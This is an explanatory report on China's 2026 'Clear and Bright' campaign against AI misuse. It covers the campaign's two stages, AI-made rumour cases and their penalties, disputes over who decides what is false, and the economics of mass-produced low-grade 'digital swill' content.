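# China's 2026 campaign against AI disinformation and "digital swill"

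## What was announced on 30 April 2026, and what a special campaign is

On 30 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, announced a four-month nationwide campaign against abuses of artificial intelligence. The campaign's Chinese title, 清朗·整治AI应用乱象, means roughly "Clear and Bright: rectifying disorder in AI applications". Its first stage covered AI services and the firms that supply them, and its second covered content people make with AI and post online, along with the accounts they use to post it. The CAC reported on stage one on 6 July and on stage two on 2 September, just after the four months ended.

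The CAC's announcement listed fourteen kinds of problem, and half the list resembles product regulation: whether a company has filed its model with the regulator, whether its filters work, and where it got its training data. English-language reports stressed disinformation, harm to children and "digital swill" (数字泔水), which are also in the announcement. "Digital swill" is the CAC's name for low-grade AI content with muddled logic, little substance or wrong values.

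### The fourteen problems

The fullest English text is GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, a rough machine translation of a post on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. At one point it translates the words for social media bots as "social Siasun Robot & Automation", which includes the name of a Chinese robot maker. Two later CAC statements, both on the Chinese website of the state news agency Xinhua, help to correct it. The July statement, 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), has the official wording for four of the stage-one headings. The September statement, 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), has it for all seven stage-two headings. Neither statement includes the headings on illegal uses of AI and on open-source models, so their exact wording is less certain.

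| | Stage one: AI services and their suppliers | Stage two: content and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public AI models without the required filing or registration | Altered versions of classic works; "digital swill" |
| 2 | Weak safety and filtering on AI platforms | False information |
| 3 | Unsafe, unlicensed or poor training data | Impersonation of real people, living or dead |
| 4 | Data poisoning: planting false or harmful material where a model will learn from it or retrieve it | Violent, vulgar and similar content |
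| 5 | Missing or faulty labels on AI-made content | Harm to minors |
| 6 | AI used for illegal acts, such as hacking or stealing data | Paid or automated accounts that fake public opinion ("water armies") |
| 7 | Lax security in open-source model communities | Illegal AI apps and services, such as "one-click undressing" |

Each stage has seven headings, but the stages divide only roughly into companies' failings and the public's. The sixth item of stage one is largely about users, such as people who attack networks with AI, take someone else's image for a livestream, or have computer-generated presenters give medical and financial advice. The last item of stage two is about products, including copycat apps, adult chat and AI fortune-telling. Face-swapping appears in both stages.

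The data poisoning heading covers both the people who corrupt AI systems' data and the AI services themselves. The CAC's targets include anyone who tampers with training data or forges authoritative-looking figures, and marketers who abuse generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. The CAC also faults AI services for failing to check cited sources against each other and for leaving out links to them.

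A few entries go beyond what most people would call abuse. Under training data, the CAC lists thin coverage and a shortage of good text alongside stolen material. Under safety, it lists models whose "value orientation" has gone astray in design, training or deployment. The list alone does not make clear when a company's data would be too thin or its model's values too far astray.

### What the short English reports left out

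Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), in the version on the Chinese government's English website, is five sentences long. It begins with disinformation, then covers minors' rights, distorted classics and digital swill, followed by a sentence on AI companies' model registration, safety reviews and training data security. It covers six of the fourteen headings and omits data poisoning, labels, impersonation and water armies. It also omits the campaign's division into two stages.

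MLex, a news service that covers regulation, summarized the campaign differently for business readers. Its report, *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026), presents the two stages in order and covers ten headings, starting with the filing of models, but doesn't mention classics or swill. The MLex and Xinhua reports differ enough that readers could mistake them for accounts of two separate campaigns.

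The CAC's later statements suggest that "digital swill", the phrase that drew foreign reporters' attention, was not the centre of the campaign. In July the CAC named five problems that stage two would concentrate on, and swill was not among them. The opening summary of its September statement also left swill out, although the first group of accounts in that statement were punished for altering classics and making swill. The evidence is thin, since both lists end with the Chinese equivalent of "and other prominent problems".

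### The CAC and its campaigns

The CAC is one office with two names. As a state body, it issues regulations under the name 国家互联网信息办公室. The same staff also serve as the office of a Communist Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The campaign statements of July and September use that office's short name, 中央网信办. English reports use either name, so readers can mistake the CAC for two separate regulators.

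Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright") is the CAC's series of internet clean-up campaigns. China Daily (2025) described it as an annual initiative to make the internet cleaner and safer. The series usually has several campaigns a year, and they can overlap. In 2026 the CAC also ran a two-month campaign against malicious hype about companies. 每经网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a page from the Chinese business outlet National Business Daily, lists that campaign among its related headlines under 29 May, when the AI campaign was a month old.

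Each of these is a "special campaign" (专项行动), a time-limited drive to enforce existing rules on chosen problems. It is not a new law, and the difference is fairly clear from the documents. For example, the CAC's rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for media that software has generated or altered, are a binding regulation. 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) carries an order number and the names of three agency heads, because the industry and public security ministries had to agree to it. Its first article cites the statutes it is based on, and its second sets out whom it binds. It took effect on 10 January 2023 and has no end date.

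A campaign notice resembles a work order. The one on hype about companies, which the China newsletter Sinocism translated as *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026), is addressed to the Party's provincial cyberspace offices. The central office tells them to start at once and continue for two months. DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022), a translation from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, has much the same address line, so the form dates from at least 2022. Companies and users are not among the addressees, and the campaign reaches them indirectly. Each provincial office presses the platforms in its territory, and the platforms are supposed to inspect themselves, fix what they find, and remove content and accounts.

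The duties come from other rules. The CAC cited its interim measures on generative AI services for unfiled models, and its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, for missing labels. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) argues that this growing stock of rules gave the 2026 campaign much more legal force than the one a year earlier. That is mostly right, but two of the rules it counts were not yet in force when the campaign began. The rule on AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality took effect only on 15 July, after stage one had ended, and the rule on digital humans was still a draft open for comment at the launch.

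A campaign has effects even though it makes no law. Every provincial office and large platform can see from the CAC's choice of targets what the regulator will be counting for the next few months. The CAC can also use a notice to introduce categories that the older rules do not have, such as "digital swill". Once the regulator tells a platform that swill is a priority, the platform has good reason to delete it, whether or not any binding text defines the word.

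### Illegal and undesirable content

Under China's general rules on online content, a platform can come under pressure to remove something that is lawful to publish. The CAC issued these rules, the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, in December 2019, and they took effect in March 2020. The rules sort bad content into two classes.

Illegal content (违法信息) is information that nobody may make, copy or publish. It includes obscene material, threats to national security, and rumours that disturb economic or social order.

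Undesirable content (不良信息) is a milder class that includes sexual innuendo and headlines that wildly exaggerate the article. Publishing it is not an offence in itself, but those who make content must "guard against and resist" it, and platforms may not show it in prominent places such as home pages and trending lists. The difference between the two classes can be one of degree, as between pornography and a suggestive pose. Platforms must act on content of either class when they find it, so the distinction matters even less in day-to-day moderation.

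Much of stage two falls in the second class. In its July statement, the CAC wrote of "violent, vulgar and other undesirable information" (暴力低俗等不良信息). The fourth heading of stage two includes AI pictures that dwell on parts of women's bodies or show revealing clothes, which would seldom count as obscene. Digital swill is hard to place in any other class unless it is also false or pornographic. Other headings cover both classes. A fabricated disaster that causes panic can be an illegal rumour, while an unfounded health tip might be only undesirable.

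English translations tend to hide the distinction because they often render 不良 as "harmful". The Chinese statements sometimes blur it too. In September the CAC urged platforms to clear out 违法不良信息, "illegal and undesirable information", as if it were a single category. Its standard phrase for the punished accounts, 依法依约处置, means that the platforms dealt with them "according to law and according to agreement". The agreement is presumably the contract users accept when they sign up. A platform can close an account under that contract even if nobody broke a law, and the phrase doesn't specify which ground applied to which account.

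### Earlier campaigns, and what reporters guessed from them

The CAC had launched a very similar campaign exactly a year earlier, on 30 April 2025. That February, it had made AI misuse a central theme of the year's Qinglang series, with plans for labelling and for penalties on people who used AI to spread misinformation or run water armies. China Daily (2025) reported in May that the campaign would last three months and have two phases. The first would cover illegal AI applications and the labelling of AI-made content, and the second would cover impersonation, rumours, false information and pornography. The CAC's aim for the first phase, quoted in Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign* (National Law Review), was to strengthen the "source governance of AI technology", and the 2026 announcement uses nearly the same phrase. By June, the authorities had acted against several thousand products,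 according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

Two more steps came in between. In November 2025 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, spoke to the Politburo, its top leadership body, about governing the online environment and called for lasting mechanisms to do it. In its April announcement, the CAC likewise tells local offices to improve their long-term mechanisms, a common but odd instruction for a four-month campaign. On 12 February 2026 the CAC opened a month-long clean-up for the Spring Festival holiday. *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) lists AI misuse among the clean-up's targets, together with misinformation and the malicious stirring-up of negative feelings. That English headline puts AI first, but the campaign's Chinese title doesn't mention AI and refers only to a festive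 and peaceful online environment.

The 2025 campaign was a close model for the 2026 one, and The Next Web openly used it to infer what the new campaign would cover. It cited the established Qinglang framework and the newer regulations, and wrote that the campaign was "expected to target" four areas: fraud and impersonation, disinformation together with water armies, unfiled models, and training data. All four have a counterpart in the CAC's list, though fraud, which The Next Web put first, has no heading of its own there.

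The article's guess also missed altered classics, digital swill, harm to minors, data poisoning and the security of open-source models. Some of these were new to the campaign. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026), published on 6 May, identified data poisoning and the security risks of digital humans and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) as the second year's additions. All three are in the first half of the list, which covers services and technology.

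## False information made with AI

The CAC's definition of false information, in GMT8 Press's translation, is fairly long and covers a good deal more than invented news.

This category begins with AI-made rumours on five subjects: politics, public policy, daily life, international relations and emergencies. The Chinese word 谣言 usually implies that the claim was made up, whereas an English "rumour" can be true. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* reported three examples that the CAC had publicized: a 5.2% death rate in 2024 for Chinese people born in the 1980s, a ban on food delivery in Guangzhou, and a fine of 1.4 million yuan (about $195,000) for a fruit seller in Shandong who had no business licence. The nearest example for international relations is fake war reports, some of which people in Gansu and Henan provinces made with AI, according to OECD's *Chinese Police Crack Down on AI-Generated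 Misinformation Online* (2026), a software-written summary in the organisation's database of AI incidents.

The definition also covers malicious hype about real events, where someone invents a cause, a detail or a later development. In one example, which did not involve AI, a 60-year-old man in Jilin province was livestreaming real flooding in July 2026 when he told viewers that five anglers had been missing for more than 48 hours. His case is in a police list published by the state broadcaster CCTV, *打击编造传播涉汛等网络谣言 公安部公布20起典型案例* (2026).

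The CAC next lists people who pose as Party bodies, government offices or news media and put out false announcements. Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a user surnamed Huang, from Guangxi, used AI to pose as police in promotional videos. A promotional video isn't quite an announcement, and the case might fit just as well under the campaign's separate heading on impersonation.

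The CAC sets a lower threshold for objecting to information in medicine, law, finance, education and similar professional fields, where it targets "unverified" or blatantly unscientific material even if it has not been shown to be false. The regulator's reporting centre had already worked on such material with the China Association for Science and Technology. In 2025 the two bodies published cases that included invented data presented as professional reports, according to MLex's *China unveils typical cases of cross-agency efforts to combat AI-generated rumors* (2025).

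When the CAC announced its results in September 2026, it put an even odder mix under this heading. According to 新华网's text, the accounts had faked disaster and rescue scenes, made up social news, spread superstition, and used digital humans to sell goods with false claims that misled older people. Superstition presumably counts as unscientific, but the sales videos look more like ordinary false advertising. The CAC named four accounts, with most of each name blanked out, and didn't say which had done what.

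### Unverified claims and honest mistakes

The CAC's definition covers false claims on any subject. In professional fields, it also covers unverified claims, which may well be true. It doesn't mention posts that mislead using only true material, such as real footage of last year's flood posted without a date, though "malicious hype" could probably include them.

Doctors and economists often publish unverified claims, such as early results from a small trial. Taken literally, the CAC's wording would cover an accurate AI-written summary of such a trial. The regulator probably does not intend this, but a platform's moderators have only the wording to guide them.

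The definition is also vague about intent. It mentions malice only in connection with hype about real events. Elsewhere, the translated text doesn't require that the person knew the claim was false, so it seems to cover someone who asks a chatbot a medical question and posts the wrong answer in good faith. Intent may not matter much for deletion, since a false flood warning does the same damage whether or not the person who posted it believed it. But it matters a lot for punishment, and the statutes that police and courts use do require it.

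A clip from the 2026 Spring Festival shows how hard it can be to say who is responsible for a falsehood. *False* (2026), by Annie Lab, a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, examines a ten-second video of a silver SUV that bursts into flames after people light a ring of firecrackers in front of it. The person who first posted it on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had explicitly labelled it as synthetic. Other people then shared it on X and Instagram as a real fire, and it collected thousands of likes. The deception came from the people who reshared the video, not from its maker, and some of them probably believed it was real.

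Intent is often easier to infer with an AI video than with a spoken or written rumour, because someone who instructs a program to make a video of a collapsing bridge knows that the bridge never fell, while someone who repeats a story about missing anglers may have heard it from a neighbour.

### The Shangyu factory fire

The best-documented court case predates the campaign by three years. Zhejiang Daily's article on digital swill, *流量垃圾背后的生意与博弈* (2026), describes the case and treats false news as the best-hidden and most destructive kind of swill, whereas the CAC lists false news and digital swill under separate headings.

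Two people, whom the newspaper calls Xiao Chen and Xiao Zhang, ran a company that made commentary videos about animation. They decided there was more money in AI and began using it to combine trending topics into news videos. In just over a month, they and about ten employees illegally bought more than 2,900 accounts on one platform and posted more than 10,000 false videos about places across China. Twenty of those videos, about police incidents, disasters and other dangers, drew over 1.6 million views.

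The two defendants' false videos included one about a fire at an industrial park in Shangyu, a district of Shaoxing. The alarm it caused led to the pair's exposure, and in July 2023 the authorities announced that they had solved Zhejiang province's first case of making and posting false videos with AI. The court convicted both of fabricating and intentionally spreading false information and sentenced each to one year and one month in prison, suspended for a year and a half.

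The accounts seem to have mattered about as much as the AI did. The 10,000 videos were spread over 2,900 accounts, an average of three to four each, which may have kept any one account from appearing to mass-produce videos. The view count covers only 20 videos, about 0.2% of the output, which averaged 80,000 views each. The newspaper gives no figure for the rest, and it's quite possible that hardly anyone watched them. Investigators had a reason to count views for those 20 because the offence applies only to false reports of emergencies.

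### Floods, car crashes and a glass bridge

Most of the 2026 cases come from the Ministry of Public Security, which ran its own campaign that year, "Clean Internet 2026" (净网—2026), alongside the CAC's. The police cases are useful for testing the CAC's definition, but they aren't results of the CAC's campaign.

On 23 July, in the main flood season, the ministry published 20 cases of rumours about floods and storms. 新华网 reported that it had already published 25. Seven of the 20 involved AI. A man in Hebei made a video of a car dropping into water where the ground had caved in. Another, in Shanxi, showed a flood crest snapping a railway bridge in Chongqing, hundreds of kilometres away. A third, in Chongqing, made up a flood in the town of Xipeng and a story in which he jumped in to rescue people. The flood cases also included a fake earthquake. In the seventh AI case, a man in Gansu forged a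 receipt for a charitable donation, rather than a video of a disaster, and told his followers that he had given the money in their name. All seven were men aged between 29 and 61, and three were over 50.

Legal Daily's *公安部公布20起涉汛网络谣言违法犯罪典型案例* (2026) called AI video one of the main methods used for online flood rumors, and seven of the 20 people in its cases used it. Of the other 13, four recut footage of floods from other places or years, one reposted a real video and added a claim that five people had been swept away, and eight only made written or spoken claims.

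In August the ministry turned to rumors about companies. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) covers 14 cases, several of which involved AI. A man surnamed Xue, in Henan, posted an AI video of a car crash. Another, surnamed Yu, in Guangxi, made AI videos that showed a crash involving a branded vehicle and the head of a company. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Videos Lead to Legal Action Against Xiaomi Defamers* (2026), another machine-written summary, says Xiaomi reported two makers of crash videos to the police. They may be Xue and Yu, but Xinhua doesn't name the brand.

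A man in Yangzhou falsely claimed that a company had used AI to generate its official video of a car drifting. He also claimed that a self-driving vehicle had hit a street cleaner. The CAC's definition fits his case poorly because it concerns falsehoods that people generate with AI. The police could still act, because the general rules on rumours apply whatever tool a person uses.

The year's best-known fake, a video of the glass-bottomed bridge over the Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon in Hunan breaking apart while people fled, came out after the campaign had ended. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) led with it when reporting on ten cases of AI-made rumours that the Ministry of Public Security published on 24 November. The maker, a user surnamed Ma, added a caption advising people to stay at home, where it was safer. The ministry's list also includes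 a fake production line for toxic artificial rice and an invented seizure of smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan ($690 million).

### Offences and penalties

The Shangyu conviction rests on Article 291-1 of China's Criminal Law. Since 2015 the article has covered invented reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters and police incidents. It applies to anyone who makes up and spreads such a report, or spreads one knowing that it is false, if this seriously disturbs social order. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven if the consequences are serious. The article sets no minimum number of views, unlike the rules on online defamation, where a 2013 judicial interpretation makes a false post serious enough for prosecution at 5,000 views or 500 shares.

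The police punish most people in the published cases without taking them to court. They use the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which covers intentionally spreading rumours and falsely reporting emergencies. In the version in force since January 2026, the normal penalty is five to ten days' detention with a possible fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about $150), and milder cases receive lighter penalties. All 20 people in the July flood list received administrative penalties. By mid-July, police had detained four people and penalized 23 others, according to OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026).

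The line between criminal and administrative cases is unclear. Police took "criminal compulsory measures" against Ma over the glass bridge, a term that covers custody, bail and similar steps before trial and does not imply a conviction. The fake flood videos were also false reports of disasters, but they brought only administrative penalties. The difference should depend on how much disorder each video caused, but the police published no view counts or other measurements for comparing them. The rice and rare earths cases, which are harder to call emergencies, were handled administratively, as expected. Most of the August company cases were too, but one led to criminal charges, which Xinhua doesn't specify.

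In August 2025, a Hangzhou court ruled against two technology companies in a civil appeal over an AI tool that wrote fake product reviews for bloggers, according to Zhejiang Daily. The court found that the service was unfair competition and ordered the companies to pay 100,000 yuan. This is the only one of these cases in which the maker of the tool was held liable.

### How many Chinese rumours involve AI

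Seven of the 20 cases (35%) involved AI, but this figure does not measure AI's share of Chinese rumours. The ministry chose the cases as warnings to the public and published the list without explaining how it selected them. Its November list contains only AI cases because AI was its subject. Striking fakes are probably also more likely to be listed than dull ones.

To measure AI's share of rumours properly, researchers would need to collect a sample without regard to how the rumours were made, then sort it by origin. The sorting is difficult. Xia Zhihua, who studies how to detect faked images at Jinan University, told Zhejiang Daily that tools now identify AI content with over 90% accuracy but still flag some genuine material by mistake. Even that error rate can badly distort a count. If AI made 100 out of 1,000 rumours and a detector was right 90% of the time about both kinds, it would flag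 90 of the AI-made rumours and 90 of the 900 others, putting AI's share at 18% instead of 10%. AI's overall share remains unclear, and anyone who quotes a figure should be able to explain how they accounted for these errors.

### The case for removal

The argument for letting the state take down AI-made falsehoods has several premises, and some are much better supported than others.

The campaign assumes that the falsehoods do harm. Li Yuan, the prosecutor who handled the Shangyu case, told Zhejiang Daily that the invented fire had caused public panic and wasted limited public resources. That is credible, and false reports during a real flood could do more harm. But the police evidence of harm is weaker than it looks. In 17 of the 20 July cases, the ministry used the same phrase about panic among some local internet users, even for a man in Shanxi whose false report was about a railway bridge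 in Chongqing. It didn't mention any evacuations or wasted rescues.

AI also has to make the problem bigger. Zhao Ruhan of the Communication University of China argued in the same article that generative AI has brought the cost of fakery close to zero, so checking never catches up. The Shangyu company's output supports this. The 13 flood cases without AI are evidence against it, since putting a false caption on an old video already cost almost nothing. AI probably adds pictures of events that never happened anywhere, and enough variety to fill thousands of accounts.

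Another claim is that corrections don't work. Fu Lunrui of Tsinghua University pointed out that AI can write a different version of a story to suit what each audience is inclined to believe, while recommendation systems favour conflict and strong emotion. Digital Economy (2026), a Chinese collection of industry case studies, adds that false material can end up in the training data of later models. These are good reasons for acting early but weaker reasons for punishing people afterwards, since a penalty in November doesn't help someone who cancelled a trip because of the bridge.

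Platforms are presumably unwilling to solve the problem by themselves, because they earn money from traffic, as do the people who post. In Yantai, a city in Shandong, police caught several groups that used AI to write hostile articles about electric cars. The groups lived entirely on their share of the platforms' revenue and never tried to extort the car makers. This suggests a remedy that doesn't require deciding whether content is true. Liu Junhai, a law professor at Renmin University, wants platforms to rebuild their payment schemes and make it harder to register accounts in bulk. Either measure would have hurt the Shangyu company badly, whatever its videos contained.

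All of this assumes that officials can tell what is false and will be honest about it when the claim is about them. The Chinese experts in the article don't discuss this assumption.

### Who decides what is false

Some of the July flood cases are troubling because the police published no evidence that the claims were false. A 53-year-old woman in Zhanjiang, Guangdong province, wrote on WeChat that a sports ground was covered with bodies and that the news didn't dare report it. She may well have invented this, but she was alleging that the authorities were hiding deaths, and the police punished her without publishing a death toll or explaining how they had checked. The police list also gives no evidence for its verdict on a man in Suzhou who wrote that a typhoon had killed several delivery riders.

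Two other people got into trouble over predictions. One posted that experts expected worse flooding than in 1998. The other gave the hours when a typhoon would reach the city of Linyi, warned that water and power would fail, and advised people to store tap water. A forecast can be baseless, and attributing one to experts who never made it is a lie. But nobody can verify a forecast on the day it appears, and storing water before a typhoon is reasonable advice.

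The regulator sometimes objects to more than falsity. In June 2026 the CAC announced penalties for accounts that had used AI to fabricate stories about the armed forces. Jiang (2026), in *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*, reported the CAC's explanation that the stories had misled the public and damaged the military's image. True stories can also damage an army's image. The "negative sentiments" that Jiang listed among the targets of the Spring Festival clean-up are neither true nor false.

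Foreign critics tend to see the campaign's targets as part of a larger censorship system. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes a system that spans public and private bodies and now runs on powerful AI. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) pointed readers to 718 leaked censorship directives that the video platform LeTV received between 2017 and 2020, and to a WeChat blogger who couldn't work out which rule harmless reader comments had broken. According to HRIC's May 2026 report, the most heavily censored topics of April included the backlash against an article in which the Ministry of State Security blamed foreign organizations for the "lying flat" trend among young people. These examples don't concern AI-made falsehoods, but they show that the platforms and officials who remove posts about fake floods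 also remove opinions.

Criticism inside China has come from the social media account of the Supreme People's Court. On 1 January 2020 police in Wuhan announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about a pneumonia outbreak, which turned out to be Covid-19. Two days later they reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang, who had warned colleagues of SARS cases. They withdrew the reprimand after he died of Covid-19. That January the court's account carried an article arguing that the rumour had not been wholly invented, and that it might have been fortunate if the public had believed it and put on masks. The article did not question the state's right to punish rumours, but it argued for tolerance where a claim is roughly right and the speaker means no harm, an exception that the CAC's 2026 definition does not include.

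The obvious reply is that most AI cases are nothing like Wuhan. Anyone can go and see that the glass bridge is still standing. A forged donation receipt is false whatever one thinks of the government. During a flood, someone has to act within hours, and the local authorities usually know the most about the state of a reservoir. People who think the police got it wrong can ask for an official review or sue.

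This reply seems right for fabricated footage. It is much weaker for death tolls, epidemics and the conduct of officials, because the authority that decides whether a post is false is also the one with something to hide, and a lawsuit months later won't restore the post while it still matters. AI could make this worse, because an official who wants a genuine video removed can now call it AI-made, as the man in Yangzhou did to a car company. No published case shows an official doing this, but such a case would look like any other entry in a police list, because the lists don't include evidence. Annie Lab, in contrast, explained what was wrong with the burning car and pointed to the original post, so readers could check.

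A narrower rule could cover only fabricated pictures, video and documents that their makers pass off as real, and require the authorities to publish their proof. It could still cover all seven AI cases in the July list, but it would not cover the woman in Zhanjiang, who used no AI and posted only a claim.

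## Digital swill: low-grade content made in bulk

It is harder to judge whether an article is "digital swill" than to check whether a glass bridge has collapsed, because the article may contain nothing false and break no law. The CAC still named swill in the first heading of stage two, next to altered classics.

### The official wording

The Chinese word 泔水 means kitchen waste fed to pigs. It closely matches the English "slop", though Chinese speakers more often call low-grade AI content AI垃圾, "AI rubbish".

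The CAC targeted this material before the campaign began. Its February 2026 plans for the Spring Festival clean-up covered "junk information", which according to Jiang included low-quality content mass-produced with AI and marked by confused logic, empty information and high similarity. A reader can spot these faults of workmanship without agreeing or disagreeing with anything in the text.

In April the CAC described swill as content with chaotic logic or emptiness, "or tendencies of incorrect values and distorted cultural cognition", in GMT8 Press's translation. This definition adds values and culture and drops the high similarity included in February. Similarity now appears further down the list, under water armies, where the CAC objects to "low-quality homogeneous content" from AI-hosted accounts (accounts that software runs as if it were a person). Similarity was the most measurable part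 of the February description, since a program can count how many sentences two articles share but can't count wrong values.

The English versions of the April text differ on whether a well-made article could be swill because of its values alone. GMT8 Press's machine translation has "or" before the part about values, which would allow this. Xinhua's summary lists muddled logic, harmful values "and" distorted cultural narratives, so an article would have to be badly made as well as objectionable. "Or" is probably right, because the machine translation, though rough, follows the full notice.

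The September results don't clear this up. All four accounts that the CAC named under this heading had altered classic novels, adding what Xinhuanet's text calls low-quality, bizarre plots to attract traffic. The CAC named nobody whose only offence was dull, repetitive AI writing. The closest cases were again listed under AI-hosted accounts, where three accounts had promoted hosting software and mass-produced near-identical copy.

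### From quality to values

In February the CAC objected to poor quality and to certain opinions separately. It targeted junk information, and it also targeted "negative sentiments", including posts that amplify "marriage fears" and "childbearing anxiety". Chinascope's *Beijing Launches Campaign to Boost Birth Rates by Censoring Anti-Marriage Content Online* (2026) treated censoring these sentiments as the purpose of the whole clean-up. In April the CAC made values part of its definition of low-grade content.

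Suppose a woman uses a chatbot to write a careful essay on why she doesn't want to marry, checks its figures and posts it once. Under the February wording, the essay is not junk. The CAC could have targeted it as negative sentiment, but its objection to her view would then have been plain. Under the April wording, a moderator who dislikes her view can call the essay swill. Suppose also that a company posts 500 nearly identical articles praising thrift. These are obviously junk under the February wording. They may still count as empty under the April wording, but their similarity is no longer part of the definition.

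Chinese writers don't agree about what swill is either. The reporters at Zhejiang Daily describe it as mass-produced, repetitive, highly stimulating, low in "nutrition" and lacking in value. Their examples include AI-written novels in which a schoolboy takes violent revenge for his classmates and gets top marks without studying. Zhao Haiquan and Liu Jiale (2026), of the China University of Political Science and Law, define it differently in *算法把“数字泔水”推给青少年，法律能做什么*, an article for China Youth Daily. For them, swill is vulgar, false or extreme content, made with or without AI, that recommendation algorithms keep pushing at people to capture their attention.

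Zhao and Liu also describe swill as "compliant but low-quality". This is somewhat inconsistent with their own definition, since Chinese rules already restrict a lot of false and vulgar content. They argue that swill doesn't fully fit even the milder category of undesirable content, and that current law has no clear standard for identifying it. If they are right, a platform that deletes ordinary swill is relying mostly on its contract with the user and on the CAC's wishes.

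### Slop, spam and disinformation

The American dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its word of the year for 2025 and defined it as low-quality digital content, usually made in quantity with AI. This definition is close to the CAC's February wording. It doesn't depend on the values the content expresses, so a video with a wholesome message can still be slop.

Spam is anything sent in bulk to people who didn't ask for it, usually to sell a product. A human can write it, and the product can be real. Disinformation is false content meant to deceive, so a single forged document is enough. Swill need not be false or meant to deceive. For example, 300 versions of an accurate but pointless article about a celebrity's lunch are swill, though the only thing they might mislead readers about is who wrote them.

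Disinformation and swill overlap in practice. The Shangyu company's 10,000 false videos were disinformation, but they were made in bulk, as swill is. Zhejiang Daily counts such fakes as swill, and most of the court and police cases it cites involve fakes of some sort. Swill therefore looks more harmful in the newspaper than it would under the CAC's narrower definition.

### How the business works

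Zhejiang Daily reported that sellers advertise software that collects trending topics around the clock, writes articles and lays them out. An operator then spreads the articles over many accounts. Platforms share advertising or other revenue with the accounts according to traffic, and the operator takes a cut.

The best Chinese example is a married couple, both born in the 1990s, whose "secret" of making money with little effort attracted wide attention in April 2026. They built an AI writing system that produced articles suited to the platforms' algorithms but of little value to readers. They signed contracts with several thousand creators and distributed the articles through more than 5,000 partner accounts, making a profit of 2 million yuan (about $300,000) a year. Zhejiang Daily doesn't accuse them of publishing anything false.

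The couple kept 2 million yuan a year from 5,000 accounts, which is 400 yuan per account, or about 33 yuan ($5) a month. Each account presumably earned more than that, since its holder would have received a share too. If a platform closed 100 of the accounts, the couple would lose only about 40,000 yuan a year, or 2% of their income, and could sign up 100 more people. The Shangyu company had to buy its accounts illegally, while the couple's partners were real people, who are much harder for a platform to distinguish from ordinary users.

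The low income per account is worth having only because the articles cost almost nothing to produce. At an invented but plausible rate of 1 yuan per 1,000 views, an article that takes 100 yuan worth of a writer's time needs 100,000 views to break even, while one that costs 0.05 yuan to generate needs 50. A business that generates its articles can therefore make money from posts that nearly everyone ignores, as long as it publishes enough of them.

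Successful makers of altered videos also sell courses that promise an easy 10,000 yuan a month. The reporters joined two or three "AI crash course" chat groups with several hundred members each. At the couple's average earnings per account, making 10,000 yuan a month would take about 300 accounts. A student with one phone is unlikely to earn that much, although a single account can do far better than the average.

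The same trade exists outside China. Roytburg (2025), in *This 22-year-old college dropout with an AI powered YouTube empire makes $700,000*, profiled Adavia Davis, an American who makes $700,000 a year from YouTube and works about two hours a day. New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* (2026) describes a cluster of YouTube channels that mostly cover the Philippines and have names ending in "updates" or "hub". Five of them were created on 23 June 2025 and posted their first videos at almost the same time two days later. Most of the videos show clear signs of automated production. The researchers could identify the network from dates, names and profile pictures, without judging the videos' quality.

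### How much of it there is, and who watches

On 1 December 2026 another Chinese regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration, announced measures against low-grade microdramas, series of very short vertical videos with soap-opera plots. *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year’s Worth of Microdramas* (Landymore, 2026) cites the regulator's figures, which show that producers released 430,000 microdramas in the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 1,800 a day. That was about thirteen times the previous year's number, and more than 90% of the 2026 releases were AI-generated.

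The regulator said platforms had removed 195,000 microdramas as vulgar and 280,000 as formulaic. The total of 475,000 is more than the eight-month output, so the regulator must also have counted older or later series, or copies of one series on several platforms. Platforms removed the formulaic series for being too similar to each other, which is the February test of swill rather than the April one.

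*More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), by the American search-marketing firm Graphite, is the best-known count of AI-written articles. Graphite took 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and May 2025 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran them through an AI detector. It classed an article as AI-made if the detector attributed at least half the text to AI. The share of AI-made articles reached about half in November 2024 and then levelled off. In Graphite's test, the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT, low enough for the main result to stand. The detector may do worse on text that people have edited or text from newer models.

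Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, tried to measure quality as well. For its *AI Slop Report* (2025), it looked at the most popular YouTube channels in each country, about 15,000 in all, and found 278 that posted only AI slop and had 63 billion views between them. Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 short videos it was shown. Of these, 104 (21%) were AI-generated. One account is a small sample, and an established user would see a different mix.

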